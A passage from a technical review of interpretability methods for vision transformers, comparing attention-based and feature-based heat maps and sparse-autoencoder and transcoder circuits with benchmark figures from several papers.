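The first factor is the length of the projected value divided by the length of the token's vector, so a projected value half as long as the vector halves the weight. The second factor gives more weight to tokens whose projected value points in a similar direction to their own vector. TokenTM treats an MLP as an attention step in which every token attends only to itself, so it can apply the same correction there. It then multiplies the tables of all the steps, starting with the lengths of the input vectors.

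The second factor is harder to justify than the first, since a head can pass on important information in a new direction. The factors also sum to 1 over all tokens, so for 197 tokens they average about 0.005. The published formula therefore shrinks the information that attention moves relative to the information that stays in place.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a DeiT classifier. They removed pixels in the order given by each map and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

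| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 25.44 | 48.70 |
| Rollout | 32.34 | 43.23 |
| Transformer Attribution | 19.00 | 57.48 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 15.88 | 57.53 |
| TokenTM | 15.75 | 58.12 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention here, although it did better on the small images of CIFAR-10. Weighting attention by gradients improved the results a lot, and TokenTM improved them only slightly more. TokenTM's lead was clearer on ViT-B, where its average change in probability was 0.764, compared with 0.714 for gradient-weighted attention.

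Wu and colleagues also tested TokenTM by adding its parts one at a time. On ViT-B, combining the gradient-weighted tables across layers lowered the first area from 31.95 to 16.98. Adding the lengths lowered it to 16.28, and then adding the directions lowered it to 16.18. About 95% of the improvement came from combining layers. The gradient already includes the projected values, which may explain why measuring them again helps so little.

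### Masks made from patch vectors

Heat maps can also start from the patch representations. The simplest approach, applying the trained classifier to each patch vector, can score the background above the object even when the classifier is accurate. Schaffer and colleagues found that the object scored higher than the background in 92.2% of images for DeiT-B, but in only 1.4% for the smaller DeiT-S.

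Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a one-layer toy transformer can implement the best rule for a simple task in infinitely many ways. In some of these, the object's patches score higher than the background's, and in others they score lower. The map therefore depends on how the patch vectors align with the classifier, and the prediction alone doesn't determine that alignment.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ViT-CX*, avoid this problem by using patch vectors only to propose regions, which they then test on the model. They argue that attention weights show how important a patch vector is to the class token but leave out its meaning, so they expect better explanations from the vectors' content.

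1. Take the patch vectors after the attention step of the last layer. In ViT-B/16, each of the 768 coordinates has one value per patch, which gives a 14 by 14 map. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a mask.
2. Merge masks that are nearly identical. This leaves 63 on average.
3. Multiply the picture by each mask, add a little random noise to the darkened areas and record the probability of the class. Correct this for the effect of the same noise on the unmasked picture.
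4. For each pixel, average the scores of the masks, giving more weight to masks that cover it strongly.

This doesn't require individual coordinates to have a clear meaning, because the model's response determines each mask's score. The noise in step 3 prevents the model from predicting an object that the mask hides. Without noise, when one mask hid a goldfish and kept the background, the model still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, apparently because the dark area was shaped like a fish. With noise, the probability fell to 0.005.

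Step 4 matters because many masks can leave a prediction intact. In 21% of ImageNet images, the average score of the masks was above 0.9. Adding up the scores would then favour the pixels covered by the most masks.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods below using ViT-B/16 on 5,000 ImageNet images. The last column shows how often the highest point of the map lay inside a box drawn around the object. TAM is a variant of gradient-weighted attention that averages the gradient over intermediate steps. Grad-CAM combines feature maps according to their gradients, and SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image.

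| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.251 | 0.517 | 60.9% |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.201 | 0.542 | 77.1% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.209 | 0.549 | 70.9% |
| TAM | 0.180 | 0.556 | 77.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.456 | 50.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.174 | 0.438 | 17.0% |
| ViT-CX | 0.161 | 0.620 | 86.4% |

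ViT-CX is ahead in every column, but only partly because of the content of the patch vectors. When Xie and colleagues removed both the noise and the correction for coverage on DeiT-B, deletion rose from 0.211 to 0.339 and insertion fell from 0.802 to 0.686, both worse than Transformer Attribution's 0.286 and 0.717. The patch vectors do contribute something, since 5,000 random masks reached only 0.323 and 0.734. A direct test of content against attention would also have to turn attention maps into masks and score them in the same way.

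### Patch vectors in a blank picture

ViT-CX changes the pixels, whereas *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) changes the vectors inside the network. Its method, CAAP, tests whether the representation at one position is enough to produce the class.

1. Run the network on the picture and on a plain white image, and store the vectors of every layer.
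2. In the run on the white image, replace the vectors of one patch and its eight neighbours with those from the picture. Do this from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network.
3. Let the class token collect information from this mixture, and record the probability of the class. This number is the patch's value on the heat map.
4. Repeat for every patch. One can do this in a single pass by giving each patch its own copy of the class token.

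The method stops replacing vectors after two thirds of the layers because patches in CLIP attended more and more to their own object up to the middle layers, then increasingly to the background. Stopping at an intermediate layer also gave the best scores. Replacing one patch without its neighbours worked worst, presumably because a single position provides too little evidence among so many blank ones.

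Like other methods that use patch features, CAAP can show that the information at a position supports the class, but not that the pixels there supplied it. A high-norm patch on plain sky could therefore receive a high value. Izadi and colleagues also acknowledge that mixing real and blank vectors produces activations outside the usual distribution, although the models still seem to work.

They compared eleven methods on ImageNet with four large models. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area in percentage points for some of these methods, where higher is better. Libra IxG+ is a gradient-based method.

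| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT III-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −11.6 | 4.8 | 10.9 | −5.5 |
| Transformer Attribution | 14.8 | 22.2 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| TAM | 19.7 | 27.4 | 22.7 | 31.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| ViT-CX | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

CAAP leads on three models and comes second to Libra IxG+ on DeiT III. Its advantage comes mostly from its deletion scores. On CLIP, for example, its insertion score of 75.9 is almost the same as the 75.8 of RISE, which uses random masks.

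Neither attention nor patch features consistently does better. ViT-CX beats Transformer Attribution on ViT-L and DINOv2 but loses to it on CLIP and DeiT III. Rollout, the only method in the table that uses attention weights alone, is last on three models and almost last on the fourth. Whether a method takes the effect on the class into account, through gradients or interventions, seems to matter most.

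*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) combines attention weights with patch representations. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. For each feature in a patch, it multiplies the feature's activity by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature. It combines these products to strengthen or weaken the patch's attention weights, then propagates the weights as in gradient-weighted attention.

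On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs, this improved on gradient-weighted attention by 10.5% to 34.8% on one measure of faithfulness and by 9.7% to 43.0% on another. The gain was a smaller 1.8% to 10.8% in a test that removes pixels in order. Šula found that neither the features' activity nor their gradients were enough alone. The other methods show the same pattern, since information about what is present helps only when combined with information about its effect.

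### Attention maps as a substitute for removing tokens

A ViT can process a picture with some of its tokens missing, which makes a direct test of each patch possible. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed one token at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell:

Δ_k = p(all tokens) − p(all tokens except k)

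They wanted to know whether models rely on cues outside the object, such as watermarks. For each image, they divided the average influence of the tokens outside the object's box by the average for those inside. They also calculated this ratio using only the most influential token in each area. A ratio above 1 means the model depends more on the surroundings than on the object.

This takes a separate run for each of the 196 patches, so Kang and colleagues tried to get the same ratios from attention maps, which need only one run. They also tried Grad-CAM. The table shows how the results of these methods correlate with the ratios from token removal, for ViT-B/16 on images that all three models classified correctly.

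| Training | Attention, average | Attention, maximum | Grad-CAM, average | Grad-CAM, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| DINO | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| MAE | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Attention maps were a good substitute for token removal only for DINO. Kang and colleagues advise against using them as a direct replacement and recommend treating them as qualitative visualisations. Their results don't favour feature maps either, since Grad-CAM did worse in every case. Each correlation compares one ratio per image, so the two maps could highlight different patches even when the correlation is high.

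Token removal can also mislead when several patches show the same evidence. Removing any one of them may change almost nothing, as Izadi and colleagues point out. Each patch would then seem unimportant, although the prediction depends on them as a group.

### Problems with the scores

Deletion and insertion tests create pictures unlike those the model saw in training, which could penalise a correct map. In the goldfish example, if a map ranks exactly the fish's pixels highest and the deletion test replaces them with a flat colour, the remaining silhouette may keep the probability high.

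Leaving tokens out avoids the silhouette. Kang and colleagues argue that it also keeps the input natural for the model, but a standard ViT normally receives every patch during training, so a picture with many missing tokens is still unusual. Measured importance also depends partly on how one removes the evidence. When Kang and colleagues added noise to the object or the background instead of removing tokens, the two tests sometimes disagreed on whether a model relied more on the surroundings. For the average ratio, the tests agreed on 79.5% of images with DINO but only 59.5% with the supervised model.

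The scores also depend only on how a map ranks the patches, so two maps with the same ranking get the same score even if one gives nearly all the credit to a single patch and the other spreads it widely. When many parts of a picture are each enough for the prediction, maps that highlight different parts can all get good insertion scores.

Another problem is that researchers usually test their own methods. In each of the three comparisons of heat maps above, the researchers' own method comes first, at least on most models. The results for older methods also differ between comparisons. Transformer Attribution clearly beats Grad-CAM on ViT-B in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but Grad-CAM beats it on all four models in Izadi and colleagues'. The models and procedures differ, and researchers adapt Grad-CAM to ViTs in several ways, so the two results could both be right. Independent tests with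 fixed settings would be more convincing.

Overlap with the object is a poor substitute for these scores because it measures plausibility, meaning whether a map looks right to a person. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, SmoothGrad had the second-best deletion score, but its maps peaked on the object in only 17.0% of images. In Kang and colleagues' study, pictures of ping-pong balls were among those where correct predictions depended most on areas outside the box, since the ball is often tiny and the surroundings reveal what it is. A faithful heat map for such a picture should highlight the surroundings, but an overlap test would count that as a mistake.

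## Circuits of patch features that leave attention out

A heat map shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but not what the network found there or how it used that to predict the class. To learn this, researchers look for feature circuits, in which each node is a feature and each edge gives the influence of one feature on another in a later layer, for example from "green" and "round" to "Granny Smith apple". Two recent projects built such circuits for ViTs almost entirely from representations, and they are the strongest case so far for analysing features instead of attention weights.

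### A survey of 6,600 features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* starts by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and a base-size DINOv2 with registers. The autoencoders keep only the largest feature values of each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty to make the features sparse.

They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Early features mostly respond to colours and lines, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but fails when a corner is split across several patches. A feature halfway through the network responds to the foreheads of various animals. They also found curve features that each respond most strongly to one angle and together cover all angles, much like those in convolutional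 networks. Other features respond to a fixed row, column or position, whatever the picture shows.

Labelling by hand is subjective, so the researchers added a blind test in which raters judged a mixture of SAE features and neurons (single coordinates of the vectors). Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. Both were harder to interpret in the middle layers, where features often represented things like a vanishing point or the gap between two objects. Neurons are a weak baseline, though, since Ghiasi and colleagues had already found them mostly meaningless in the deeper layers.

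### Linking the features

To connect features in neighbouring layers, the researchers use attribution patching. The direct way to measure how much a feature u affects the prediction through a later feature d is to set u to a neutral value, let only d respond and record the change. This takes a separate run for every edge, so attribution patching estimates the change from gradients:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀)

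Here m is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and u₀ is the median value of u over the dataset. Suppose "green" has a value of 0.5 in a picture and a median of 0.1. If raising it by 1 would raise "Granny Smith" by 0.6, and raising "Granny Smith" by 1 would raise the class score by 2, the edge has an importance of 2 × 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.48. The estimate assumes these rates stay constant over the whole change. The researchers also correct the gradients with an existing method, because gradients in ViTs tend to be noisy.

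The circuit has one node per feature and layer, with the feature's activity averaged over all tokens. For ViT-B/16, this replaces 197² = 38,809 pairs of tokens with a single edge. The researchers average because modelling attention from token to token, as is common for short texts, would produce circuits too large to read, and because many tokens contain similar features. Averaging also makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so it takes only a few seconds per image.

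Attention still contributes to these edges. The term ∂d/∂u covers all the computation between the two layers, including the attention step, so influence that travels from one patch to another counts towards the edge, but the circuit doesn't represent that influence separately.

To keep the circuit small, the researchers select the few features in the last layer that matter most for the class. They then work backwards to the first layer, selecting in each layer the features with the strongest edges to those already chosen. With three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple begins with green colours, followed by round shapes in layer 6, round fruits in layer 8 and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

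### How much of the prediction the circuits explain

The researchers evaluate the circuits with three measures. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is enough for the prediction. They replace all features outside the circuit C with their median values and compare the class score with those of the full network G and an empty circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

If the full network scores 10, the empty circuit scores 2 and the circuit scores 8, the faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 75%. Completeness tests whether the circuit is necessary. The researchers remove the circuit from the full network and compute the same ratio. A low ratio is good, and they report 1 minus the ratio. Causality tests whether the circuit's features in one layer affect those in later layers. The researchers remove the circuit's features in one layer and measure the average percentage by which its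 later features fall.

The table gives the faithfulness for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE features, basic method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| SAE features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The basic method uses uncorrected gradients and selects features by their total effect on the prediction, not by their edges to the features already chosen. Correcting the gradients accounts for most of the improvement, so a circuit's quality depends heavily on how one estimates its edges.

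The figures are less impressive for the small circuits that people read. Each score is the area under a curve over eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them. An empty circuit scores zero, so if the eleven sizes counted about equally, no score could exceed roughly 95%. The completeness scores reach 99.8%, so the area must be measured over the actual size of the circuit, which lets large circuits dominate the score. A method would also score 94.1% if its circuits explained nothing until they contained 5.9% of the features, and everything from then on. With about 3,000 features per layer, 5.9% is nearly 180 features, while the published diagrams show three.

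This way of scoring probably also favours SAE features over neurons. Neurons are rarely inactive, but most SAE features are inactive in any one picture. Leaving those features out therefore has little effect, and a circuit with a tenth of the features may include nearly all the active ones.

Causality is the measure that comes closest to testing the connections, but it removes a whole layer of the circuit at once, so it doesn't test individual edges either. The lead over random circuits is smaller on this measure, with the supervised ViT scoring 54.5% compared with 35.6% for random features. An older method for convolutional networks reached 57.2%, although its faithfulness was only 56.3%.

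A practical test gives more direct support to the small circuits. In ImageNet, freight cars often carry graffiti, and classifiers learn to rely on it. The circuit for one such picture contained a graffiti feature that fed into the "freight car" feature. The researchers found similar cues for six other classes, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds, and removed one feature for each class. They then measured how well the class score separated pictures of the object from pictures of the cue alone. The result rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses the whole training set of each class reached 0.917. The researchers chose classes with known cues and picked the features by hand, so the test doesn't show whether they would have found an unknown cue.

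### Circuits read from transcoder weights

The edges of the residual replacement model must be recalculated for every image. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) also looks for connections that hold for all images. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, so transcoder features describe a computation rather than a state.

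In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x_l for the MLP input at layer l and φ for a function that makes the features sparse, the features and the predicted output are

z_l = φ(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec,k→l z_k

Because the weights are fixed after training, one can read a connection between two features directly from them. The connection is strong if the vectors that the earlier feature s adds to the residual stream point in the direction to which the later feature t responds:

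w(s → t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t) · (encoder vector of t)

This formula gives some pairs of features a large weight even though they are rarely active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by how often both are active together. A weight of 2 between features that are active together 1% of the time becomes 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 between features that are active together 20% of the time becomes 0.1.

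To check these global circuits, they took 50 ImageNet classes and set the ten upstream concepts with the largest weights to their average values. The table shows the accuracy.

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
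| Top ten by both | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, far more than in any of the controls. DINO's fell by much less, 0.14. Removing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little here. Random removal is also a weak control, since each layer has 6,144 features and most random ones are inactive in a given picture. The ten concepts chosen by joint activity are a fairer comparison because they occur with the class, and removing them lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 0.10.

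For single pictures, Chen and colleagues also estimate edges from gradients and sum each feature's edges over all positions. These circuits were more faithful than circuits from sparse autoencoders with the same number of features and sparsity, by an average of 24.4% for CLIP. The comparison may not hold for the residual replacement model, which gets much of its score from its gradient correction.

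Chen and colleagues tested the picture-level circuits on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs most water birds with water and most land birds with land. A classifier on top of CLIP recognised only 48% of the water birds photographed on land. They traced one circuit for pictures with water in the background and another for pictures with land, then treated features that appeared in only one of the two as background and removed them. This raised accuracy on water birds on land to 71%, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 60% for a method in which people choose the concepts to remove. Removing the same number of random but highly active features lowered accuracy to 22%, so the choice of features matters.

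Accuracy on land birds photographed on land fell from 98% to 95% at the same time, so some of the gain could come from a general shift towards answering "water bird". Chen and colleagues report results only for the two groups photographed on land. Results for birds photographed on water would show how large that shift is.

The global circuits also let researchers search for misleading cues without labelling them first. Chen and colleagues look for concepts that have a large weight for a class but rarely occur with it in a mixture of three datasets. In a supervised ViT, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, as the residual replacement model had. This agreement is good evidence that the features are real, because the two projects trained different dictionaries and measured the connections differently.

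### What disappears with the tokens

Both kinds of circuit show that graffiti contributes to "freight car", but not whether the graffiti is on the train or on a wall behind it, because the sum over positions is the same in both cases. Effects from different positions can also cancel out. If "grass" raises "cow" by 0.3 from the patches right below the animal and lowers it by 0.3 from more distant ones, the total is zero and the circuit has no edge between "grass" and "cow", although the network relies on where the grass is relative to the animal.

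In the residual replacement model, line features combine into curve features, as they do in convolutional networks. But lines form a curve only if they are in the right positions relative to one another. The curve circuit lists the lines without their positions, so it leaves out the part of the computation that makes them a curve.

The circuits don't show which head carries an influence either. A gradient through an attention step can also mix two effects. A feature may be part of the content a head passes on, or it may change the attention weights and so let in content from elsewhere. The papers on both projects acknowledge the gap. The residual replacement model paper says that the model captures attention only indirectly, through gradients, and leaves the class token's interactions with the patches to future work.

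The gap is wider with transcoders because they approximate only MLPs. The formula for the global weights contains no query, key, value or output matrix, so it describes only how one feature affects another within the same token. Attention affects these weights only through statistics on which features are active together. Suppose an attention head moves information from a door patch to a wheel patch, where a "car" feature then becomes active. The transcoder can show that "car" responds to the information from the door, but not why the head attended to the door.

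This doesn't make the circuits wrong. A researcher could also split the sum for a single interesting edge back into its token pairs and examine those, which takes far fewer resources than keeping all the pairs for every edge.

### Vision-language models and the return of rollout

The missing locations became a practical problem when Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced circuits in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google that answers questions about pictures. Gemma's ViT encodes the picture as 4,096 patch vectors, which the model pools into 256 image tokens. A language model then processes these tokens together with the text.

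Yang and colleagues replaced the language model's MLPs with transcoders and calculated how much each feature influences later ones. They froze the attention patterns at their values for the given input, which makes the influences add up exactly but leaves the patterns themselves unexplained. Some circuits passed a strong causal test. For a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet", they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those found in a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to ones related to Earth.

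Labelling such features was harder. If a feature responds to a word, one can read the word, but an image token is a vector that may contain information from anywhere in the picture. To interpret the image tokens, Yang and colleagues applied attention rollout to the last layers of the image encoder, using only the heads with the most concentrated attention. The feature-based method therefore still needed attention maps to locate its features. They report that the maps are hard to read and sometimes miss the relevant region. This is unsurprising, since rollout ignores what each token passes on and did poorly as a heat map for ViTs.

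Finding the heads that carry image information also requires interventions. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, first blocked single heads from reading the image. In 80% of cases in one model with 7 billion parameters, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score, probably because other heads compensated. They then blocked many groups of heads and fitted a linear model that predicts the score from the heads left intact, with coefficients that give each head's contribution. These contributions did not necessarily follow the attention weights on the image, so the weights alone would have been a poor guide to the heads these circuits leave out.

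### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Language model researchers faced the same gap earlier. Kamath and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question for which their older circuits showed only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". They address this by using the features to explain the attention scores.

With f_a(i) for the activity of sparse autoencoder feature a at token i and e_a for its direction, the split of a score into pairs of features is

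score_ij = (1/√d) Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (e_a W_Q W_Kᵀ e_bᵀ) + remaining terms

The remaining terms come from biases and from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The part in brackets depends only on the network's parameters. If this part, divided by √d, equals 0.5 for "wheel" and "painted metal", and the two features have activities of 4 and 2, the pair adds 4 to the score. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used the same decomposition on a small model that plays the board game Othello. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats the part in brackets as a potential that can be studied without any input.

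Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. For feature s at source token j and feature t at receiving token i in the next layer, a head's share is

f_s(j) × f_t(i) × A_ij × (e_s W_V W_O e_tᵀ)

This combines the attention weight with a measure of how well the passed-on content matches the target feature.

In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later had to continue it after the word "Aunt". The heads that retrieved "Sally" matched features for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the "Sally" token when calculating the attention scores of selected heads, but left the token otherwise unchanged. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. Unlike setting a head's weights to zero, this intervention tests only routing.

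The method explains scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A term that adds 4 to one token's score has no effect on its weight if every other token receives the same 4, because the softmax cancels it. Finding out why a head ignored the other tokens still requires manual inspection. The experiment also required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads, which Kamath and colleagues attribute to later heads compensating for earlier ones.

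No one appears to have published this analysis with sparse autoencoder features for a ViT. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) lists autoencoder-based methods only for language models in its overview of related work. For vision, it lists trained probes and the singular value decomposition that Pan and colleagues used.

The number of terms is an obvious obstacle. If 35 features are active in each token, a single score has 35² = 1,225 terms. ViT-B/16 computes about 5.6 million scores per image, or roughly 6.8 billion terms. Language-model studies often use texts of 10 to 20 tokens, which produce far fewer terms. But an analyst needs only the terms for the heads and tokens behind an edge of interest, and sparser attention would reduce the number further. In a language model trained to have sparse attention, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention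 via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traced 80% of the influence of "large" features on the answer "small" to five pairs of keys and queries.

Standard ViTs would also suit the method because their residual stream carries positional information from the start. The survey of 6,600 features found position features there, so the pairs could cover position as well as content. Many language models instead add positional information inside the attention step, where a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream can't capture it.

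The closest existing study of a ViT explains part of a head's attention by position alone. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) examines how attention keeps apart two objects of the same kind, such as two zebras. It compares pairs of patches on the same animal with pairs on different animals, matched for distance and direction. The score is how often the pair on the same animal is more similar, so 0.5 is chance. Across eight pre-trained ViTs, the similarity of the residual-stream vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63, while the best comparison based on queries and keys scored 0.62 to 0.81. The information must be present in the residual stream, because queries and keys are computed from it, but a simple similarity measure detects it only weakly. A circuit that averages "zebra" over all tokens would lose the information about which zebra each patch belongs to.

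The researchers then looked at one head in the tenth layer of DINOv2. They averaged its keys at each position over many images, and found that a quadratic function of row r and column c explained 91% of how the average key varies. A query therefore gives each position a score of the form

F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc

where the five coefficients are dot products of the query with fixed vectors. With α = 2, γ = −2 and the others at zero, the score is highest at r = 0.5, so the head reads from a horizontal band there. Patches on the same zebra tend to produce similar coefficients and so read from the same region, even if one shows the head and another a leg. In DINOv2 and most of the other models tested, changing this part of the query redirected the head towards another individual.

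The formula only partly predicts where the head attends, because the keys also depend on what each patch shows. Pairs of features could help explain the rest of the score.
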